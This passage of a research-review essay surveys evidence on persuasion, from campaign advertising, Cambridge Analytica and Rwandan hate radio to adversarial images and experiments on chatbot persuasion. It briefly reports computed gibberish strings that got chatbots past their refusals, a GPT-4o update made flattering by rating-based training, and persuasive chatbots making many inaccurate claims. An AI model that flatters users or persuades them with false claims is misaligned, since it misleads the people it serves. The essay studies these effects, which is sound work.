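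Kalla and Broockman argue that by the end of a campaign most voters have heard the arguments they care about and use the party label to decide how to vote. Their other results fit this explanation. Campaign contact moved votes by about three percentage points on ballot measures, which carry no party label. Contact many months before a general election also seemed to persuade people, but the effect had disappeared when researchers checked again later. Television advertising follows a similar pattern. In elections from 2000 to 2018, each airing seemed to have two to four times as much effect in races for Congress and governor as in presidential races, and at least ten times as much in races for lower state offices, whose candidates few voters know.

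Working America did better in some places by running experiments early in the campaign to find which voters were responding, then focusing on people like them. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than its usual targeting, according to Kalla and Broockman's *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017). The method did not find persuadable groups in every election.

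A small average effect could hide large effects that cancel out, such as when an advertisement appeals to independents but puts off everyone else. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for such effects during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed a sample of Americans either real campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked them about the candidates. They tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments on 34,000 people.

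The advertisements moved people's opinion of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, and attacks worked about as well as praise. In a few of the weekly experiments, opinion shifted by nearly half a point in one direction or the other, but overall the results varied no more than chance would explain.

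Campaigns also run tests like these for themselves, and usually keep the results private. For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues obtained one testing company's complete archive, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive included the failures, publication bias could not inflate the results. The average advertisement moved voting choices by 0.8 percentage points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in that year's other races and 2.3 points in the 2018 races. The tests measured these effects right after people watched the advertisement, which makes them a useful baseline for later experiments with chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects on people watching at home.

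Some advertisements in the archive worked noticeably better than others, but nobody had a reliable method for writing the better ones. The researchers checked popular theories about anger, new facts, testimonials and negative tone, but each explained very little. Features that seemed to help in 2018 did not help in 2020, so campaigns had to test an advertisement to find out whether it worked.

Voters see many advertisements, so the combined effect might still be large. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, with experiments on 62,831 users who had agreed to take part. For six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in some participants' feeds with other advertisements. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

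The removal had no detectable effect on what people knew, whether they voted or how they felt about Donald Trump. The estimate of feelings about Trump was precise enough to rule out a change of more than about a fortieth of a standard deviation. One reason may be that campaigns were mostly addressing their own supporters. Nearly half of the presidential advertisements asked for donations, and only about a quarter tried to persuade anyone.

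Meta employees co-authored the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. The result applies to the last weeks of a contest in which most people had already made up their minds.

Other field experiments on digital advertising agree with it fairly well. In 2020 the progressive group Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on anti-Trump social media advertisements aimed at about two million people in five closely fought states. That was $4.46 per voter, according to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. The advertisements did not change overall turnout. They seemed to raise it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lower it by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards Trump, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan, 2024)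 reports three British trials in which advertisements got plenty of clicks and other engagement but no extra registrations.

Effects this small can still decide an election. About six million people voted in Florida in 2000, and George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. One in 800 of those voters is about 7,500 people. No campaign reaches everybody, and opponents campaign too, but a party that persuades slightly better than its opponent could win a race that close. Coppock makes the same point about his own results in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020). Hewitt and colleagues add that testing helps rich campaigns most, because they can afford to show the advertisement that tested best to millions of people.

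### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, claimed to do much better than this. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said the firm had four or five thousand pieces of data on every adult in the United States and could match each message to the recipient's personality. In his example of advertising for gun rights, an anxious voter would see a burglar breaking a window, while someone who valued tradition would see a father and son hunting.

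In March 2018 newspapers revealed that some of the data had come from a personality quiz that Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the University of Cambridge, had run on Facebook. The quiz collected information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million people, most of whom had never seen the quiz. It was a serious breach of privacy, and many people also took it as proof that the firm could steer voters.

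Researchers who did not work for the firm published the best-known experiment on the idea a year after the election. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used the pages people had liked on Facebook to guess whether they were extraverted or open to new experiences. The researchers then showed these people advertisements for beauty products and games, worded either to suit that trait or not. For one game, the standard advertisement promised "intense action", and a version written for introverts offered a way to wind down. The Psychologist reports that matching the message to the person produced up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases.

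Those percentages describe changes in very small numbers. The largest of the three campaigns reached about 3.1 million people, of whom 390 bought something. At that rate, a 50% increase means roughly one extra customer for every 20,000 people who saw an advertisement. The extra sales could be worth money to a shop, but nearly everyone who saw the matched version ignored it too.

Dean Eckles and two colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the comparison was not properly randomized. Facebook's software shows each version of an advertisement to the people in the chosen audience who seem most likely to respond, so different versions may reach different people. The extra purchases could therefore have come from who saw the advertisement rather than from its wording. Matz's team replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign each person to one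 version before Facebook's software selected who would see it.

Cambridge Analytica executives told The New York Times in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles in the Trump campaign. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spent more than two years investigating the firm and its parent company, SCL, and seized their computers. In 2020 it reported that the companies had mostly used well-known techniques and common software, and that Nix's claim about the number of data points may have been exaggerated. The firm's predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for the people whose data it had used to build its models, and some staff had privately doubted them. The regulator also found that the firm had not been involved in Britain's EU referendum beyond some early enquiries.

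The regulator was investigating the use of personal data and did not measure votes, but the Facebook experiment of 2020 gives some idea of what targeting achieves. For some participants, the researchers removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using lists of supporters, visitors to a website or people who resembled them. Most of the presidential advertisements were of this kind, and removing them also had no detectable effect once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. As far as anyone knows, these campaigns did not target people by personality, so a better version of Nix's method remains possible, though nobody has shown that it changes votes.

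### Conversations at the door

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla also found one of the strongest effects of ordinary talk. In 2014 two other researchers reported that a short conversation with a gay canvasser changed people's views on same-sex marriage for months. When Broockman and Kalla tried to run a similar study, they noticed that the original data did not look genuine, and the journal *Science* retracted the paper in 2015. They then ran their own experiment in Miami, where campaigners were trying to reduce prejudice against transgender people, and published it in 2016.

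The method is called deep canvassing. Canvassers asked voters to talk about a time when someone had judged them for being different, rather than reciting arguments to them. They encouraged voters to connect that experience with what transgender people go through. The conversation lasted about ten minutes. A control group talked to canvassers about recycling, and everyone answered surveys that appeared unrelated to the visits.

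Three months later, voters who had had the ten-minute conversation still felt warmer towards transgender people than the control group did. The difference was larger than the average change in Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. However, the researchers had invited more than 68,000 voters to take a survey, and only 501 both answered it and talked to a canvasser, so those voters were unusually willing to take part.

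In later experiments on attitudes to immigrants and transgender people, the effects were smaller but again lasted for months. When canvassers gave arguments without exchanging stories, the conversations had no clear effect. The method seems to depend on voters thinking the matter through for themselves. It is also slow, because a canvasser can have only a few such conversations in an evening.

### Partisan television and hate radio

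Fox News started in 1996, and over the next four years only some American cable companies offered it. In a 2007 study, Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns with and without the channel and estimated that it had raised the Republican share of the vote in 2000 by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Only some people in the towns that had it watched Fox, so the effect on actual viewers must have been larger. Fox persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of the viewers who would not otherwise have voted Republican, depending on how the audience is counted.

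That range is very wide, and the towns might have differed in ways the researchers could not see. Broockman and Kalla ran a controlled experiment in September 2020, paying regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. After a month, these viewers knew more about stories CNN had covered and Fox had not, and some of their opinions had shifted. Most then went back to Fox, and the changes largely faded.

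The worst example of mass persuasion in this literature comes from Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a radio station that broadcast in Rwanda in 1994. In about a hundred days that year, Hutu soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. RTLM's announcers called the Tutsi "cockroaches" and urged listeners to kill them.

Rwanda is hilly, so one village could pick up the radio station RTLM while a similar one behind a ridge could not. In a 2014 paper, David Yanagizawa-Drott used these differences in reception to estimate the station's effect, measuring participation in the violence by the number of people later prosecuted in each area. He attributed about 10 percent of the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators, to RTLM. Militia violence also rose in villages that could not receive the station but were close to ones that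 could, and this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

The political scientist Scott Straus had reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2007 after interviewing convicted perpetrators. Most said that neighbours, officials or militiamen had recruited them in person, and few gave the radio as their main reason. This testimony is fairly strong, because people imprisoned for murder have good reason to blame a broadcaster. Later critics objected that a map of radio signals shows only who could have listened, and that prosecutions count killers imperfectly.

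The two accounts may be compatible. If the radio persuaded a few men in a village and those men recruited others face to face, the recruits would truthfully say that a neighbour had persuaded them. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is right, about 90 percent of the violence would have happened without RTLM, because the army, the militias and much of the government were organizing it.

### Why some messages work

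A leaflet about a ballot measure can give voters information they lack, and RTLM also gave its listeners information. It broadcast the names of people to kill and where they might be hiding, and it let listeners know that the authorities wanted the killing and would not punish it. People who would never attack a neighbour alone may do so if they expect everyone around them to join in. A broadcast helps them coordinate because each listener knows that the others have heard it.

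Since 1977, psychologists have found that people rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and her colleagues showed that this happens even when people know the statement is false. Participants who knew what a kilt was still found the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots somewhat more plausible if they had seen it before. The change is usually a fraction of a point on a six-point scale, but a television channel can repeat a claim every day for years.

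Messages also work better when they suit what the audience already wants or believes. Maja Adena and her colleagues studied radio in Germany after the Nazis took control of it in 1933. Nazi broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and seem to have backfired where it had been rare.

Drawing on evidence like this, the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to fool than most of us suppose. They compare a message with what they already believe, weigh any reasons given for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means them well. Mercier thinks evolution favored this caution because if listeners believed whatever they heard, liars would exploit them until they were better off not listening at all, and communication would collapse. His view fits the findings that campaigns can barely move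 voters who know the candidates and that most prisoners in Korea kept their political beliefs.

Mercier answers the objection that millions of people believe false things by arguing that many of these beliefs have little influence on what people do. In 2016 a rumour spread that associates of Hillary Clinton were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria. Someone who really believed this ought to have tried to rescue the children. One man went there with a rifle and fired it, a few people left the restaurant one-star reviews, and almost all the other believers did nothing. Mercier suspects that most believers already disliked Clinton and welcomed a story that justified their dislike.

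This reply does not cover every case. In polls taken after the 2020 election, around two-thirds of Republicans said that Biden had not won legitimately, and on 6 January 2021 some of them broke into the Capitol to stop Congress confirming the result. Those who believed the claim had checked it in the way Mercier describes, since it fitted their view of their opponents and came from a president they trusted. Such checking makes it hard for a stranger to implant an unwelcome idea, but it gives much less protection against a trusted source who is wrong or lying.

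Mercier's argument is also difficult to test after the event, because whenever a false message succeeds, someone can say it must have fitted what people already believed. To avoid this, researchers have to measure beliefs before the message arrives and predict where it will work. Adena and her colleagues came close, because their evidence of local antisemitism included medieval pogroms, which happened centuries before radio.

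## The search for inputs that fool human perception and choice, since 2018

When broadcasts and leaflets work at all, it is because of what they mean to the people who receive them. Computer programs can also fail because of changes that mean nothing to anyone. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) shows the standard example, a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly. After researchers added a faint, noise-like pattern, too small a change for an ordinary image file to store, the program labelled the photograph a gibbon with high confidence.

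Programs that handle sound and text have the same weakness. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) describes noise that a machine interprets as "OK Google, take a picture". In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues computed strings of near-gibberish that made chatbots answer harmful requests they would normally refuse.

These failures in machines suggest a newer form of the programming claim. Perhaps hidden inputs can make people go wrong too, and a computer could find them. Vicary and the preachers had to guess which words would work, but a computer can search through millions of candidates.

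### How a computer finds the input

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) stress in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the change to the input can be visible. The definition also doesn't require people to disagree with the machine, because then nobody could make an adversarial example for a person.

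To a classifier, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. For an image x, the classifier gives every possible label a probability. An attacker who wants it to see a gibbon looks for a change δ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L(δ) = −log P(gibbon | x + δ)

The attacker also sets a limit, ε, on how far any one number may move. The search then goes like this:

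1. Compute the gradient of L, which says how much L would rise or fall if each number in the image went up slightly.
2. Move every number a small step in the direction that lowers L.
3. If a number has moved more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit.
4. Repeat until the classifier answers "gibbon".

Tiny changes are enough because there are so many of them. Suppose all n numbers matter equally and their effects add up. If every change pushes towards "gibbon", the total effect grows in proportion to n. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their total effect typically grows only with √n. For 150,528 numbers, the computed pattern therefore has about 388 times the effect of random noise of the same strength. Real classifiers are more complicated, but this explains how a pattern that looks like noise can fool a classifier when random noise of the same strength does not.

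The first step requires access to the model's internals, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. However, an image that fools several classifiers often fools another that the attacker has never examined. Researchers therefore made images to fool computers and showed them to people.

### Altered pictures

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a machine had given to adversarial images. In one experiment, the attack had changed about 2 percent of the pixels, near the edge of the picture, and 87 percent of participants guessed better than chance. However, the participants were predicting the machine's mistake, not making it themselves. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, also argued that the agreement depended on which answers people could choose from. For example,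 one network had labelled a fluorescent orange curve a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess if nothing else on the list is orange or curved, so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives.

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether images altered to fool classifiers also fool people. They computed changes that fooled ten classifiers at once, after adding to each a layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. Then 38 people saw the pictures for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by masks, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

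Participants made more errors on a cat picture altered to look like a dog to the classifiers than on the original. They also made more errors on it than on the same picture with the pattern added upside down, so general damage to the image was not the whole explanation. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, for example calling an aeroplane altered towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the answer the alteration targeted more often than chance.

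*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same sessions and puts the increase in errors over the upside-down pattern at 4 to 9 percentage points. When 50 other people could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, they were wrong 13.5 percent of the time with the computed pattern and 8.9 percent with the control. The team conceded that the pattern might simply have covered up useful parts of the animal.

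They then ran three experiments with smaller changes and no time limit, each with about 390 people. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The picture might show an omelette, with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People picked the version that the classifiers favoured about 54 percent of the time in one experiment and 56 percent in the other two, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Participants gave different answers to different questions about the same pair, so they were not just choosing the clearer picture.

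Even a change of at most two brightness levels out of 255 affected people's choices. In the third experiment, they chose the computer's target 52 percent of the time with changes this small, compared with 85.3 percent for a classifier that had played no part in making the images. This is good evidence that people are sensitive to patterns they would dismiss as noise. But nobody mistook the omelette for a cat, and the question forced people to choose when nothing else in the two pictures could guide them.

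Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far larger effects. They used classifiers that had learned to resist the smallest changes by training on correctly labelled adversarial examples. They also altered the images more. If spread evenly, the largest of their main alterations would change every pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255, compared with at most 16 in Veerabadran's paired pictures. The altered image was still less than a quarter as far from the original as two unrelated photographs typically are from each other.

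The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from nine kinds of animal. About 90 percent of the time, they chose an animal other than the one in the original photograph. About 60 percent of the time, they chose the animal that the computed changes were meant to suggest, compared with 11 percent by chance. Changes computed from ordinary classifiers had almost no effect on people.

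These people may not have been fooled. An artist can turn a drawing of a duck into a rabbit with a few strokes, and a viewer who then says "rabbit" is right. The small changes made using Gaziv's classifiers seem to have similarly turned pictures of one animal into pictures of another. That is impressive control over what people see, but it works by adding visible features of the second animal. Elsayed and colleagues kept their changes small enough that people with unlimited time would generally still give the original label, and the effects were much weaker.

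### Models of one person, and models that fail

People can see the same ambiguous picture differently, so Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a model for each viewer. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, they generated almost 20,000 images of handwritten digits that were ambiguous to classifiers and collected judgments from 246 people. A model adjusted to one person's answers predicted that person's judgments about 5 percentage points more accurately than a model of the whole group.

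The researchers then brought 18 people into a laboratory and fitted a model to each after 500 trials. They used these models to generate new digits for pairs of participants. Each digit could pass for either of two numbers, and was meant to make one person see a 3, for example, and the other a 5. Pairs split between the two intended numbers about 3 percentage points more often than they had with the first set of digits. When they did split, each person saw the number meant for them about 12 points more often.

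Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for images on which the models predict people's choices poorly. They used four attack-resistant classifiers to generate 1,008 images on which two of them confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched their choices about half the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them about 86 percent of the time.

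The design guaranteed part of this result. Every answer had to match exactly one of the two classifiers that disagreed, so the average across all four could only be 50 percent. A fairer comparison used 17 classifiers that were not used to make the images. They matched a participant's answer 67.3 percent of the time, while participants matched one another 81.3 percent of the time. Someone who uses such a model to search for inputs that fool people will often find inputs that fool only the model.

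### Steering choices in games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, studied choice rather than perception. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game. A second program then played against this network until it learned to steer the network towards a target behaviour. Finally, the second program played against new people.

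| Game | People the imitation learned from | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target square |
| Press a key for one shape but not another | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with the shapes in random order |
| Invest money with a partner | 232 | 209 | The program earned more than a partner that played at random |

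In the first game, participants chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever their choice paid out. Before each choice, the program decided which squares would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. It learned to reward the target square early in the game. Once a person had settled on that square, the program assigned the other square's rewards to turns when that person was unlikely to choose it.

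The gain of 20 percentage points over an even split is large compared with most effects in this field, and it depended on a good model of people. When the program instead learned its strategy against a standard learning algorithm, it achieved only about 58 percent against the imitation human. The participants reasonably preferred the square that had been giving rewards, but the program had arranged those rewards to steer their choices.

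In the investment game, the program learned to repay people generously at first and then keep their money. Another version, trained to equalize earnings and tested on 155 people, narrowed the gap. In the shape game, the program could change only the order of the shapes, and it produced about two extra errors in 350 trials.

Researchers have since begun to describe misleading advice from AI systems in similar terms. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes an experiment in which an attack counts as successful when people trust a wrong answer backed by a plausible explanation. Such an explanation is closer to an ordinary lie than to a hidden trigger, because people can read and check it.

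### How far a person resembles a model

Inputs that fool people in this way probably exist. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, that makes mistakes on ordinary noisy images will also have adversarial examples, because images contain so many pixel values. People make such mistakes, so the argument applies to them. It does not show that the same images will fool both people and machines, or that anyone can find the ones that fool people.

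A search can work without a gradient. Reznik and colleagues tried images, kept the more successful ones and varied them. But a single search could take 11,000 images, and the classifiers returned exact probabilities for each one. A person gives only one answer each time, gets bored and remembers the last attempt. An experimenter needs about 4,900 answers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a single image shifts choices from 50 to 52 percent. Dezfouli's team considered training their program directly on people but rejected the idea as unfeasible because it needed too many trials. In the investment game, they instead trained it against the imitation player for up to a million steps.

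A company with millions of users does not need to return anyone to their earlier state, because it can try each version of a message on different people, and it might collect 4,900 answers in minutes. A chat system could also learn from how users react over months of conversation, and it could learn to flatter them without anyone planning it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

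But flattery is a familiar way to please people. So far, the searches that had large effects on people found things that already meant something to them, such as the features of a frog, a run of rewards or a generous partner. The seemingly meaningless patterns, which come closest to a secret code, shifted choices by a few points. (Flashing images can trigger seizures whatever the viewer thinks, but they cannot make the viewer take a particular action.) Better searches may therefore produce more persuasive inputs without producing one that works regardless of a person's judgement. Experiments on conversations with AI test persuasion more directly.

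Elsayed's and Veerabadran's teams both worry that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make them look more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran's team adds that a weak effect could matter across a whole population, and mentions research on priming, much of which has since failed to replicate. Neither team tested judgments of trustworthiness, although doing so would be fairly easy. Even if the effect appeared when people compared two versions of a face, researchers would still need to test whether it persisted when voters also knew the candidate's party.

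Some results would greatly strengthen the analogy with hacking a computer. A team could compute a phrase or pattern that looks meaningless, name in advance a real decision it should produce, and show it without a time limit to people who had not taken part in the search. The decision should be one most of them would otherwise not make, such as giving money to a cause they oppose. If most of them made it and stood by it a week later, and an independent laboratory got the same result, that would be the first good evidence for the programming claim. A more modest warning sign would be personal models that steered people much better than group models on choices that matter to them, and kept improving with more data.

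## Experiments on persuasion by AI, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He had little evidence for this, and an analysis from the same year found that AI was, on average, no more persuasive than people. Since then, researchers have had chatbots argue for positions with tens of thousands of people and measured how far people's opinions moved. The chatbots argue in ordinary sentences, without hidden patterns or computed triggers.

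### The first results

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4, which argued against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) notes that the experiment did not compare GPT-4 with human persuaders, but that earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs had been far less successful. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported that chatbots could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

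Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters about 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. Without those details, it was about as persuasive as the human debaters.

Later that year Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies and found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. Results varied a good deal with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

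### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the persuasiveness of 19 AI models in experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked by text for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points. An effect of ten points could mean that everyone moved ten points or that one person in five moved fifty, so it does not mean that one voter in ten changed sides.

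The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, had an effect of 11.8 points. An earlier version moved people 41 percent further in conversation than with a 200-word message.

The researchers then estimated how much different changes to a chatbot added.

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of the same size | +3.5 points |
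| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | +2.3 points |
| The same method (commercial models) | +0.6 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. This changed their persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power. GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

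To make a chatbot more persuasive, the researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. A good laptop can run a model of that size, so persuasive AI is not limited to the companies with the biggest computers. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment was simpler but made no reliable difference.

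Personal information helped much less than Cambridge Analytica had claimed. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and reasons, and others also got nine facts such as age, gender and party. No version added more than a point. Salvi's experiment had suggested that a few personal details matter a great deal, but it had 900 participants and left a wide range of plausible effects. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to, because any chatbot can respond to what a person has just said, even without a profile of them.

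The researchers also gave the chatbots one of eight instructions. The plainest, "Be as persuasive as you can", produced an effect of 8.3 points. Telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Telling it to use deep canvassing, the exchange of personal stories that had reduced prejudice in door-to-door conversations, worked less well than the plain instruction. This may be partly because a chatbot has no experiences of its own to share. The door-to-door experiments were also about feelings towards a group of people, whereas these were mostly about policy.

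The most persuasive instructions also produced the most checkable claims. When asked for facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims in a typical conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but with so few instructions, the true figure could have been almost anything above zero.

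The changes that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, possibly because a chatbot that has to keep producing facts runs short of accurate ones.

### Voters in three countries

In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

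Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes these effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. The comparison is reasonably fair, since the advertisement tests also measured opinions straight afterwards, but a conversation lasts several minutes and an advertisement perhaps thirty seconds. The weaker American result also fits the finding that campaigns have little effect on voters who already know the candidates.

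The chatbots mainly used facts and evidence, as in the British experiments. Some of their claims were wrong, and in all three countries the chatbots that supported candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI, which these earlier experiments had not shown. They ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people, and used six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

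In the first three experiments, a participant rated one of ten British policy proposals and was then matched at random with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The two took turns typing messages about it for up to ten rounds, typically for 14 minutes, and the participant then rated the proposal again. People in the control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

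To find good human persuaders, the researchers ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 online workers tried to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The best performer in each group won £1,000, and every persuasive conversation earned extra money.

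| Human persuaders | Number | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The first four rows compare the humans with AI conversations from all three experiments, and the last row uses only AI conversations from the experiment with the coached debaters. On that stricter comparison, the debaters were 6.0 points behind the AI before coaching.

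During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's views, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. When they returned to the task, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance.

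The best individual debater had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. These estimates pull extreme scores towards the group average, because someone can easily get lucky over only twenty or so conversations. But even without that adjustment, no more people beat the AI than chance would produce.

### Holding the AI to human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Multiplying the average reply length by the average number of turns gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation from the AI and about 280 from a coached debater.

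The researchers therefore ran another version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds and keep its replies to about 51 words. The models were bad at counting words, so each day the researchers reset the length they asked for:

next target = (E − p·M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the intended average length, p is the share of conversations already finished, and M is the model's average length so far. If a model had averaged 61 words over the first 40 percent of its conversations, the next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 61) / 0.6, or about 44 words.

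Under these limits the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. So the AI did not seem to have any skill at arguing that champion debaters lacked, though it could put far more in front of the reader in the same sitting.

This experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The chat system also put the humans at some disadvantage, because they could not paste text or type while waiting for a reply. This kept them from using AI to write their messages, but it also kept them from using prepared paragraphs. A campaigner with a good file of such paragraphs might close part of the gap. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

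An earlier version of the paper made the bolder claim that AI had beaten "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 462*). The current version limits the claim to text conversations and the experts who took part, which is closer to what the experiments can support.

Outside researchers can use the data and code but can read only 24 of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute withholds the rest because they contain personal details and because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

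### Claims, true and false

The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Hackenburg and colleagues sorted the conversations into 13 groups by experiment and type of persuader, and compared the average number of claims in each group with the group's average change in opinion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion between groups. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference in persuasion between AI and humans was small enough to be due to chance.

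Counting only the accurate claims gave a worse prediction, accounting for 75 percent of the variation. This makes sense if false claims persuade people too. Suppose two chatbots each make 30 claims, and one gets 28 right while the other gets 20 right. If they are equally persuasive, the total number of claims predicts this, but the number of accurate claims would wrongly predict that the second chatbot is less persuasive.

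The participants were very poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that the other side had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what they read was false. They were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

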